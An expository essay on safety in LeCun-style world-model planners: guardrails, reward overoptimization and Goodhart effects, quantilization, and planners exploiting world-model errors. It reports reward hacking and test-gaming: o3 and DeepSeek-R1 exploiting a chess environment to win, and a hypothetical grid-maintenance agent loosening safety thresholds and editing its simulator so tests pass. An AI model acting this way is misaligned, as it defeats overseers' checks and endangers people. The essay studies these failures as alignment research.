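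A shopping test had the same structure. An agent had to get a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. In one run, the unguarded agent removed several cheap items but kept one that cost $101.99, and finished at $118.98. ReGuard got the same cart down to $40.94. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, against four or five for the unguarded models from the same family, but GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training. In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver. Failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent with an ordinary driver, and from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent with one who followed only advice that sounded urgent. Pandya and colleagues had put the correct steering direction in ReGuard's prompt, so this test measured how well it could persuade rather than judge danger.

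Pandya and colleagues note that other groups have trained safety filters on camera images and laser scans. The approach fits awkwardly with LeCun's programme. In his Brown lecture, he advised researchers to replace reinforcement learning with model-predictive control, except to correct the world model or the critic when a plan goes wrong. ReGuard's estimate of future danger does resemble a critic, and it has the same weakness as the critic in the wet-floor example. Pandya and colleagues trained it for one fixed definition of failure, so a new safety rule requires retraining. It also needs a simulator that reliably shows failures, which exists for cars and shopping carts but not for most tasks people would give an assistant.

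### Writing a cost for kindness

A collision is easy to define, but LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to cover more than collisions. His 2022 paper suggested that the cost should be high when a robot wields dangerous tools and low when it perceives joy in the people around it, so that it would act with something like empathy. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on designing motivations for such systems, objected in 2023 that nobody knows how to write the code for such a cost. His critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, raises the same objection about obedience.

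LeCun's paper describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes worked out a possible way to build them. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby feels joy, is praising the robot or is in pain. Developers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, which makes them so delirious that they thank it repeatedly. The scene could get top marks for joy, praise and company, with nobody in pain. Making the guardrail a hard constraint wouldn't help, because the ratings don't cover what is wrong with the scene.

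Byrnes doesn't say that a robot would do exactly this. He argues that the rating network and the critic, which predicts future ratings, both have to produce sensible scores in situations unlike any in their training. An agent that could invent new technology would constantly have such situations among its options, and its search would favour plans that either network wrongly scored as good.

Freezing the cost creates another problem, which Byrnes raised in the discussion below his post. If the world model keeps learning, the numbers in its embeddings can change meaning while the cost that reads them stays the same. A frozen pain detector might end up measuring something else. V-JEPA 2 freezes its encoder, which avoids this problem, but the encoder then learns nothing new.

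A comparison by Pandya and colleagues shows how much the quality of the judge matters. They trained two recovery policies in the same way but with labels from different judges. The policy trained on labels from the guardrail with access to the true state got the car to its goal in 81.9 per cent of runs, compared with 44.4 per cent for the policy trained on a language model's verdicts on which actions were safe. Newer models would be better judges of driving, but there is no true state against which to check a model's judgments of kindness.

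LeCun's answers predate Byrnes's post. In a 2019 exchange with Stuart Russell and others, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he said it would be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He said competent designers would also include a way to add terms after unforeseen bad behaviour, much as education and laws do for people. His 2022 design added a trainable part to the objective.

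Simple hardwired rules are a good solution when harm is easy to measure. A limit on an arm's force or a minimum distance between a blade and a person can be set without defining kindness, and a household robot with twenty such rules could be useful and reasonably safe. But Byrnes is concerned with systems that could do scientific research at a human level, and limits on force and heat wouldn't stop such a system from misleading the people who fund its laboratory.

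LeCun's trainable critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost, so if that cost leaves out kindness, even a perfect critic will leave it out too. Developers could instead train the critic on human judgements, but it would then be much like Byrnes's rating network, and designers would no longer be writing the objective.

In the 2022 paper, LeCun says that neither learning nor outside modification may change the intrinsic cost, so repairing it with new terms would mean putting them in the trainable part or waiting for a new version of the system. Manufacturers already correct cars and software through new versions, and designers could correct the dish robot in the same way. Byrnes doubts that this would work for a cost that misjudges unfamiliar situations, because fixing one case doesn't fix the others. For example, a rule against heroin drips doesn't cover sedatives. Repair also depends on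 somebody noticing the failure. If a delivery robot passes too close to people, they will complain within a day, but an assistant could give slightly misleading financial advice for a year without its guardrail flagging a single conversation.

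## What stronger search does to an imperfect cost function

Byrnes worried that a planner's search would favour plans that a learned cost wrongly scored as good. The chance of finding such plans depends on how hard the system searches, and researchers have a standard way to measure that.

### Best-of-n selection

The easiest search to analyse is best-of-n selection. A model draws n candidates at random, and the system keeps the one with the highest score, or equivalently the lowest cost. The optimization strength grows with n, and researchers measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is the average, over the outputs the search selects, of ln(probability with the search ÷ probability without it), and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n,

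KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, rank all possible candidates by score and let u be a candidate's percentile, from 0 to 1. Every u is equally likely without selection, but selecting the best of n changes the density to n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower. Averaging ln(n·u^(n−1)) under that density gives the formula, which comes to 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. For a language model, which can produce the same answer twice, the formula is an upper limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter limits.

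Best-of-n is a weak optimizer because each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many candidates. Drawing 8,000 candidates at once gives at most 8 nats. V-JEPA 2's robot planner also tried 8,000 candidates per action, but it spread them over ten rounds and moved the centre of its search after each round. This kind of search can end up much further from its starting point.

### One flaw in a thousand

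Suppose the true value of the candidates follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A scorer rates 999 candidates in 1,000 perfectly. The remaining one is a flaw, which gets a very high score but is truly worth −5. Best-of-n picks a flaw whenever the draw contains one, so

expected true value = 0.999^n × m(n) − 5 × (1 − 0.999^n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from the bell curve. The last column of the table shows a different scorer for comparison. It has no flaws, but it adds a random error to every score, also from a bell curve with standard deviation 1.

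| n | KL (nats) | Chance of picking a flaw | True value, rare flaw | True value, noisy scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | −2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | −5.0 | 2.7 |

With the flawed scorer, the true value peaks at about 1.9 near n = 50, and by n = 500 selection does worse than a random pick. With the noisy scorer, more search keeps helping. A developer who tested both at n = 100 would see no difference between them. (The same kind of selection acts on a world model's errors in predicting states.)

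The two scorers differ in the tail of their error, meaning how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses scores that equal the true goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, optimizing the score does very little harm. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, true value falls as the score rises among the highest-scoring candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this analysis to errors that depend on the goal.

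### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize them.

- In the regressional kind, the score is the goal plus noise, so selection partly rewards luck. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. For normal distributions centred on zero, the expected true value is the score times Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)). The noisy scorer above loses half its apparent gain this way, but the true value never falls.
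- In the extremal kind, the score tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Longer answers may be better answers up to a page and worse beyond it.
- In the causal kind, the score and the goal go together without one producing the other. If informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer raises its score but doesn't inform anyone.
- In the adversarial kind, an agent manipulates the score itself.

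In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately exploits flaws in its objective. Newer models are capable of it. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to beat a chess engine. When the models judged that they couldn't win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

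### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under some conditions, optimizing an incomplete objective always ends badly. In their model, the world has several attributes that people value, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The objective includes only some of these attributes, and the agent keeps raising its score on that objective for as long as it can.

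For example, suppose a recommender system fills ten slots on a screen, x with posts that earn clicks and y with posts that users are glad to have read. The true value is √x + √y, but the objective counts only x. The system starts at x = 1 and y = 9, a value of 4, and switches one slot a day from the second kind of post to the first. The value rises to 4.5 after four days, falls back to 4 after eight, and ends at 3.2 after nine, when y reaches zero.

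The loss stops there because y can't fall any further. The theorem concerns attributes that can. It establishes that optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the true value below any given level, under two conditions:

1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute brings less and less extra value for the resources it uses.
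2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition is also necessary, because without it an agent can optimize some incomplete objectives forever and still keep returning to an acceptable state. Both conditions are plausible for a system that runs a company, but the second hardly applies to a dish robot, whose worst failure is breaking a set of plates. The theorem also gives no timescale.

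Even a small reward for something that is only a means to the goal can make the highest-scoring policy one that never reaches the goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal gives a large reward M, followed by a very long stretch with no reward. If the objective also mistakenly gives M/20 for every step spent at an intermediate stage, the highest-scoring policy is to stay there. With M = 100 and a stretch of 1,000 steps, staying averages 5 per step, compared with about 0.1 for finishing.

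Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe in the hands of an agent that knows its environment and optimizes perfectly. Their bound is

information ≥ (1/p) × D(v, b)

Here p is the chance that an agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome if it tried. The safety threshold is v, and b is roughly the value that results from optimizing an arbitrary objective. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. With p at one in a million, v at 0.5 and b at 0.01, D is 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, a small amount. Marklund and colleagues arrive at prohibitive amounts by supposing that specifying a single safe outcome could take terabytes. Their proof also assumes that the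 value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of others. Human preferences are more regular than that, so the bound probably overstates the difficulty.

They also proved a result in favour of moderate search. Even when the objective can contain very little information, some objective makes a sufficiently restrained agent more useful than an agent with no information.

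### Measurements on language models

Having people judge tens of thousands of answers is expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized against the small models and scored the results with the large one. With d = √KL, the true score followed

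- d(α − β·d) for best-of-n
- d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α sets the early gain and β the later damage. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the true score peaks at about 1,400 candidates, and it would take some 200 billion to cancel the gain completely. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more search.

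At equal KL, best-of-n had gone further than reinforcement learning, both in improving the true score and in damaging it. KL is a poor measure for comparing the two, partly because training can raise it by changing a model in ways that don't affect the reward. A KL limit that is safe for a training run may therefore be too loose for a search at inference time. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

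So moving the optimization from inference into training doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve even fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. But developers can lower n before the next question, whereas an over-optimized network has to be retrained or replaced with an earlier version. This advantage of explicit search supports LeCun's side.

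Later work concentrated on inference. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a threshold, and observed this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose with n and then fell. They also proved a limit that applies to every selection method. In the worst case, the shortfall from a good policy is at least

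¼ × √(C × ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers and C measures how rare the good policy's answers are in the original model. If the good answer appears once in 100 tries, C is 100, and an average squared error of 0.0004 can mean a shortfall of 0.05. A reward model that looks accurate on typical answers can thus be much less reliable on the rare ones that a search is meant to find.

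Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and scored them with a reward model that was misleading only for the top-scoring few per cent. Even when only the top 5 per cent were affected, best-of-n, which always takes the highest scorer, did noticeably worse from about n = 50 than a softer rule that just gives high scorers better odds. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs. In some runs, performance rose and then fell as selection got stronger, and where a reward model's scores conflicted with the truth throughout, the best policy was not to select at all.

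They also offer a proof that the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, which would let a developer who finds a peak stop looking for a better n. The theorem is too broad as stated. It holds for best-of-n if the true value, plotted against the score, turns at most once. But suppose answers are worth 1 when they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then averages 0.41 at n = 1, 0.63 at n = 3, 0.30 at n = 30 and 0.95 at n = 300, so a developer who sees only part of the curve can easily misjudge the rest.

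Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth, up to 300,000 comparisons and n up to 8,192. In their theory, the largest possible gain, in standard deviations of true reward, is about

√(2 × min(KL, ln M))

where M is the number of comparisons. Search beyond a KL of about ln M is wasted at best. Doubling the possible gain takes roughly the fourth power of the data, so a designer with 100 comparisons would need 100 million. The experiments fitted the predicted growth with M closely, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The theory also contains an ideal scorer, which gives each answer its average true value in light of the data. With that scorer, the true value levels off under more search and never falls.

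In most of these experiments, another model serves as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out a further gap, between the labels people give and what they actually want.

### Remedies and their prices

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. In the example with the rare flaw, a developer would stop at n = 50. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best setting needs a sample of candidates with known true values, or a stronger judge to supply them. If the developer checks 300 candidates, there is a 74 per cent chance that none is a flaw, and the method would then give no signal to stop.

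Another option is to subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, this penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, with no improvement at any given KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a weaker penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true value if the error is light-tailed, but that with heavy-tailed error some policies get enormous rewards while being no more useful than the original model. Suppose a policy gives 1 per cent of its probability to an answer that the original model would produce once in a million tries. Its KL from the original model can still be less than 0.1 nats. If that answer is mistakenly scored at 10,000, the average reward rises by 100, although 99 answers in 100 are the same as before. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be light-tailed,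 but other cost functions may not be.

Pessimism lowers a candidate's score when the scorer is uncertain about it. One version trains several cost models and uses the worst score that any of them gives, so a bad candidate gets through only if every model misjudges it. If three models each misjudged one candidate in 1,000, independently of one another, only one in a billion would get through. But models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, and if they shared half their mistakes, the rate would only drop to about one in 2,000. Huang and colleagues' version uses a single reward model and limits how far the selection can concentrate on rare answers. They proved that its performance doesn't deteriorate however large n becomes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes that method as too conservative in practice, because it rejects good answers that are only slightly unusual. It proposes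 training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lowering a candidate's score where the prediction fails. With this method, accuracy on GSM8K kept rising with n. But every form of pessimism can reject some of the best plans because they are unfamiliar.

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, gives a guarantee without any knowledge of where the flaws are. The system ranks candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. This raises the probability of any candidate to at most 1/q times what it was, so

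expected harm with quantilization ≤ (1/q) × expected harm without it

In the flaw example, q = 0.1 gives a 1 per cent chance of a flaw and an expected true value of 1.7. At q = 0.01, the chance rises to 10 per cent and the expected true value to 1.9. At q = 0.001, every pick is a flaw. Best-of-n has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q, but a planner that keeps moving the centre of its search does not.

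The guarantee is useful only if plans drawn from the original distribution rarely cause harm. Quantilization also has to be applied to whole plans. If a robot quantilizes each of ten steps separately at q = 0.1, the factors of ten multiply, and the bound allows ten billion times the original harm. Quantilization also can't achieve much that the original model almost never does, which excludes most of the scientific discoveries people hope to get from stronger systems.

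### Is there a principled limit?

Maier and colleagues conclude from the mathematics of Goodhart effects that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because models, data and computing power are finite.
2. The objective never captures exactly what developers want.
3. Under strong optimization, such gaps do serious harm unless the error has a thinner tail than the goal.
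4. Nobody can write the goal down mathematically, so nobody can measure that tail or locate the breaking point in advance.
5. Optimized agents tend to acquire subgoals such as staying in operation, so passing the breaking point could mean losing control of them for good.

The first two steps are sound. Maier and colleagues note that the results behind the third step cover only certain families of distributions, and they call the harmful case a "plausible default". The fourth step is too strong for systems with a usable stand-in for the truth, since Gao and colleagues predicted the best-of-n curve far beyond the data they had fitted. The step is much more convincing for goals such as kindness, which have no such stand-in.

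Maier and colleagues make a good case for caution, but not yet for any particular limit. They suggest stopping early "to leave a safety margin", or restricting the model's capacity. But developers can't tell how large the margin should be if nobody can locate the breaking point, and the argument alone gives them no way to distinguish a sensible limit from a ban. Quantilization partly solves this problem because its limit depends on how often the original model does harm, which developers can estimate, and on how much extra risk they will accept. It suits explicit search better than training, which has no direct equivalent of a limit on n or q.

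### When correction comes in time

In the 2019 debate, LeCun replied that designers can add terms to an objective when a system misbehaves. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix a flaw once they have found it, but they object that there are too many possible flaws to list in advance. The question is then whether designers can correct flaws as quickly as the search finds them.

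Suppose the flaws in the earlier example come in ten equally common kinds, and the designers have removed nine of them. One candidate in 10,000 is still a flaw. Best-of-1,000 is now worth 2.5 instead of −2.0, so the corrections have clearly paid off. But if the system also becomes ten times faster and picks the best of 10,000, the value drops to −1.7. Each tenfold increase in search requires a tenfold reduction in flaws, and the remaining kinds are usually the ones that are hardest to notice. (A harm estimator that vets a large number of plans comes under the same pressure.)

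Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when regular corrections guarantee improvement. The agent must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. At each review, the designers must make the objective count the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. If the recommender's designers review it weekly, the value has fallen from its peak to 4.2 by the time they do, which is still above the starting value of 4. If they review it every ten days, the value has already dropped to 3.2. They also need to measure whether users are glad to have read the posts, because clicks keep rising even after the value starts to fall. The agent must not interfere with the correction.

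Marklund and colleagues describe a case in which reviews would come too late. A coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards fewer outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers can read and edit every term of this objective at any time, but each review would show fewer outages and all tests passing until a blackout occurred.

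## How planning exploits errors in the world model

Even with a perfect cost function, a plan can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the world model mispredicts its outcome, and the search has no way to separate the two cases. Researchers call the second case model exploitation, although it involves no intent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that a plan can be the best available inside the model and still be unsafe to carry out.

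For an action sequence a, let

C_pred(a) = C_real(a) − ε(a)

where ε is the model's optimism about that sequence. Suppose every available plan would really cost 10, and the predictions are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of 10 predictions averages about 8.5, and the lowest of 1,000 about 6.8, but the robot pays 10 either way. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, show that for N such plans the gap grows roughly as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the spread of the errors. An error that affects all plans equally doesn't matter, because it leaves their order unchanged.

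Exploiting the model's errors does harm when they are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose a planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted score. Familiar plans have a true score of 10, which the model predicts to within about 0.1, while unfamiliar plans have a true score of 12, which it predicts to within about 1. With 10 plans of each kind, the lowest predicted score is 9.8 on average for familiar plans and 10.5 for unfamiliar ones, so the planner usually makes the right choice. With 1,000 of each, the averages are 9.7 and 8.8, so the planner picks an unfamiliar plan with a true score of 12.

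This is why plans drift away from the training data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that the usual cost, which measures the distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's, does nothing to keep actions or predicted states close to that data. The model's errors depend on how close the plan stays to the data. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found that both prediction and planning were substantially worse where recordings were sparse.

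### Gradient search and adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is typically an image with tiny changes that make a classifier mislabel it. To produce one, a computer keeps the classifier's weights fixed, calculates how each pixel affects the score of the wrong label, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. A gradient-based planner does the same calculation with actions instead of pixels and predicted cost instead of the label's score. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, split the direction in which it moves the actions into two parts:

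−∇C_pred = −∇C_real + ∇ε

Following the slope of the true score improves the plan, while following the slope of the model's error, ε, increases the model's overestimate of the plan. The error's slope can be the larger of the two even when the model is accurate. For example, if ε = 0.01 × sin(1000a), where a is the action, the error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Ordinary training reduces the size of prediction errors but does not directly reduce their slope. Small slopes can also add up over a long plan. A plan of 16 steps for a body with 48 controls consists of 768 numbers, and if shifting each one adds only 0.001 to the overestimate, the total is about 0.77.

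*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, measured the effect in PointMaze, a simulated navigation task. Gradient search steadily lowered the predicted distance to the goal but didn't lower the real distance. The cross-entropy method, which samples plans and doesn't need gradients, produced almost no gap between the two distances.

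The world model was then retrained in two ways. The first added the planner's action sequences to the training data, along with the outcomes a simulator gave for them. The second, adversarial training, slightly altered recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the prediction error, and trained the model to predict correctly despite the changes. The table gives success rates.

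| Task | Gradient search, original model | After training on its own plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

The extra data didn't solve the problem, which suggests that unfamiliar states are only part of it. Adversarial training worked better, apparently because it smoothed the predicted cost, and gradient search then took about a tenth as long as the cross-entropy method. But this training covers only small changes to recorded data, so it doesn't make the model reliable everywhere, and allowing larger changes can make planning worse. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) instead changes the planner to use only gradients with respect to actions, ignoring those with respect to predicted states.

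### Errors over the horizon

Errors also grow along a plan, because each prediction builds on the one before. If each prediction adds an error of up to δ and the model multiplies existing errors by up to L, then after H steps the error can reach

δ × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

With δ = 0.01 and L = 1.2, that is 0.07 after five steps, 0.26 after ten and 4.7 after 25. With L = 1, it would be only 0.25 after 25 steps. A planner also favours action sequences along which the model's errors add up to a good predicted result, so it doesn't take an average path through the model.

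Success falls steeply as the goal gets farther away, and compounding error is only one possible cause. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that a planner using LeWorldModel solved 94 per cent of Push-T tasks when the goal was 25 steps away, 53 per cent at 50 steps and 18 per cent at 75. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. A planner that looked five steps ahead still succeeded only 41 per cent of the time when the target was twenty steps away, down from 92 per cent when it was five steps away. With the learned model, the success rate at twenty steps was 40 per cent, so nearly all of the failure came from the planner's short horizon.

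Alrasheed and colleagues found that, for distant goals, planning as far ahead as the goal raised success from 30 to 47 per cent, despite the additional prediction error. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes a fall in success from 94 to 26 per cent in another task to the planning objective, not the predictor. A falling success rate is therefore weak evidence of exploitation unless someone also compares predicted and real outcomes.

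### When more search helps

Several experiments in 2026 made that comparison by carrying out the plans a search had considered. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) increased the search in Push-T from 320 candidates per plan to 9,000, and success with a single plan rose from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent. This is strong evidence against the idea that more search in a learned model generally makes results worse. But the model's ranking was a poor guide to which of the final candidates would succeed. In PointMaze, after the larger search, the candidate it ranked first succeeded 75.7 per cent of the time, while one chosen at random from the final candidates succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time.

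Jia and colleagues separated two kinds of failure by using the model to score a plan known to work. If the known plan has a lower predicted cost than any plan the search tried, the search missed it, and more search may help. If a plan that fails has a lower predicted cost than the known plan, more search probably won't help. In Push-T, with a model called DINO-WM, 29 of 34 failures were of the first kind. In Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, all 67 were of the second.

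Quadrupling the search raised Push-T successes from 62 to 70 out of 96, but Metaworld successes went from 45 to 43 out of 112. (A second model improved from 27 to 34 in Metaworld, which could be chance.) The scoring function itself was sound, because when Jia and colleagues applied it to real outcomes in Metaworld, it rated a successful plan above a failed one 94 per cent of the time. When they applied it to predicted outcomes, it did so 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The search used the cross-entropy method, which samples plans, so sampling doesn't always protect against exploitation. When Jia and colleagues stored the model's weights with less precision and kept the Push-T tasks the same, most failures changed from the first kind to the second.

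Liu and colleagues examined gradient search in H-JEPA, the planner with several levels. In the ant maze, the real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps of the search but had risen to 23.4 after ninety. The gap between the predicted and real errors roughly doubled over the search. The model picked the best of eight plans produced by long searches 12 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, but it picked the best of eight recorded action sequences 27 per cent of the time. A model can therefore help compare ordinary plans but be useless for comparing plans already optimized against it.

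These models also work only in a narrow range of conditions. In late May 2026, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues), another paper co-authored by LeCun, reported how models performed when details of the Push-T scene were changed. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 50.8 per cent to 6 per cent with a different background colour, and to 12 per cent with a different block shape. Two other models also did worse in almost every variation. These failures don't show exploitation, since nobody optimized the scene against the model, but they show that small changes can lead a planner to rely on bad predictions.

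### Keeping plans where the model works

One common remedy is an ensemble, several world models trained separately. Where they disagree, they are probably guessing, so the planner minimizes

average predicted cost + λ × disagreement

With a large λ, the planner avoids unfamiliar plans, including good ones, and may not even become safer. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested such a penalty on a simulated robot moving among fixed and moving obstacles, and collisions rose from 26 to 34 per cent. The models disagreed most where motion was hard to predict, which had little to do with where the obstacles were, and the penalty pushed the robot toward predictable routes close to them. Wang expects such penalties to work better when the robot can observe everything and costs vary smoothly.

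With the same world model, replacing disagreement with a penalty for plans predicted to come close to obstacles cut collisions to 1 per cent. This penalty is essentially one of LeCun's guardrail costs, and it worked even though the model was imperfect. But the planner compared only 50 candidates at a time, so it had little chance to find plans that exploited the model's errors.

The models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that long predictions in a widely used type of world model tend to drift back toward familiar states. Disagreement then shrinks as the predictions move further from reality, so the penalty disappears when the predictions are least accurate.

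A more direct approach is to keep plans close to recorded behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a network on recordings to propose plans. They then adjusted each plan with only five steps of gradient search through the world model, penalising moves away from the proposal, and the planner chose the result with the lowest predicted cost. Success in the ant maze rose from 67.6 to 89.1 per cent with a twenty-sixth of the computation. In Metaworld, Jia and colleagues got better results without using the model to choose. Averaging the 30 most relevant demonstrations solved 127 of 168 tasks, while using the model to select one of them solved at most 87.

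This remedy mostly limits the robot to what someone has demonstrated. Averaging also fails when demonstrations differ in ways that matter. In one test, the agent had to pass through a door, which the demonstrations reached at different times. Using their average solved 3 of 64 tasks, while starting the search from the demonstrations solved 59. The remedy works by keeping planners out of situations their training never covered, which limits LeCun's hope that they will handle such situations.

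Frequent replanning restricts plans less, and in Zhang and Li's PointMaze test it raised the success rate from 77 to 91 per cent. It takes more computing time, however, and helps only if the robot can recover from the first mistake. Most of the planning failures in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* were irreversible. In the paper's Cliff task, planners failed in 41 to 76 per cent of trials when the goal was forty steps away.

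### Guardrails under search

A guardrail that checks predicted states inherits the model's errors, and searching over more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose a fifth of a robot's candidate plans pass too close to a person, and all of these score better on the planner's objective than any safe plan. The guardrail rejects any plan that the model predicts will pass too close, but in 1 per cent of the unsafe plans the model gets the person's position wrong and the guardrail accepts the plan. If these errors are independent, the chance that the robot carries out an unsafe plan is 1 − 0.99^(n/5) for n candidates, which rises with n.

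| Plans compared | Chance of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 87% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

The guardrail rejects 99 per cent of unsafe plans in every row. With enough candidates, some unsafe plans always get through, and these score best on the planner's objective. The model's predictions therefore have to be accurate for the plans the search selects, which is much harder than being accurate for typical plans.

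*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a simulated robot whose world model made such an error. When the robot approached a danger missing from the training data, the model predicted that it would teleport to safety, so the safety filter did not intervene. The paper proposes a filter called UNISafe, which treats states as unsafe when the models in an ensemble make different predictions about them. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe on a simulated car that entered a slippery patch and went 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. The ensemble's predictions hardly differed, and the car crashed. In a robot-arm task, UNISafe was instead too cautious and often stopped the arm from finishing.

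Some of this caution is unavoidable, because a filter can't separate a safe action from an unsafe one when both have the same embedding. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures the smallest share of safe actions that a filter must reject to avoid accepting any unsafe ones. A separate encoder trained for safety gave the lowest share.

### Errors that the robot can measure

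LeCun's side can reasonably reply that after every step, a robot can compare the state it predicted with the one it observes, without asking anyone. Cao and Bansal built a filter on this comparison. It draws a sphere around the next predicted state, with a radius based on recent errors, and rates the action by the most dangerous state inside. In the driving task, when the car reached the slippery patch, the measured error jumped, the sphere grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. In the robot-arm task, the filter reduced failures compared with one that didn't adapt, but more tasks remained unfinished when Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model.

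They don't claim a formal guarantee of safety. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but with the settings for the simulated arm, the limit still allows this on about 30 per cent of steps in a long run. The filter also reacts only after an error has appeared, which is too late if the first bad prediction leads to a broken vase.

Unlike a model error, a wrong objective produces no mismatch between predicted and actual results. When the dish robot threw the dishes away, it predicted a cost of 2 and got a cost of 2. Only a person who looked in the bin could tell something was wrong. Model errors are therefore easier to correct than errors in the cost function, provided the encoder registers the mismatch and the robot survives the mistake.

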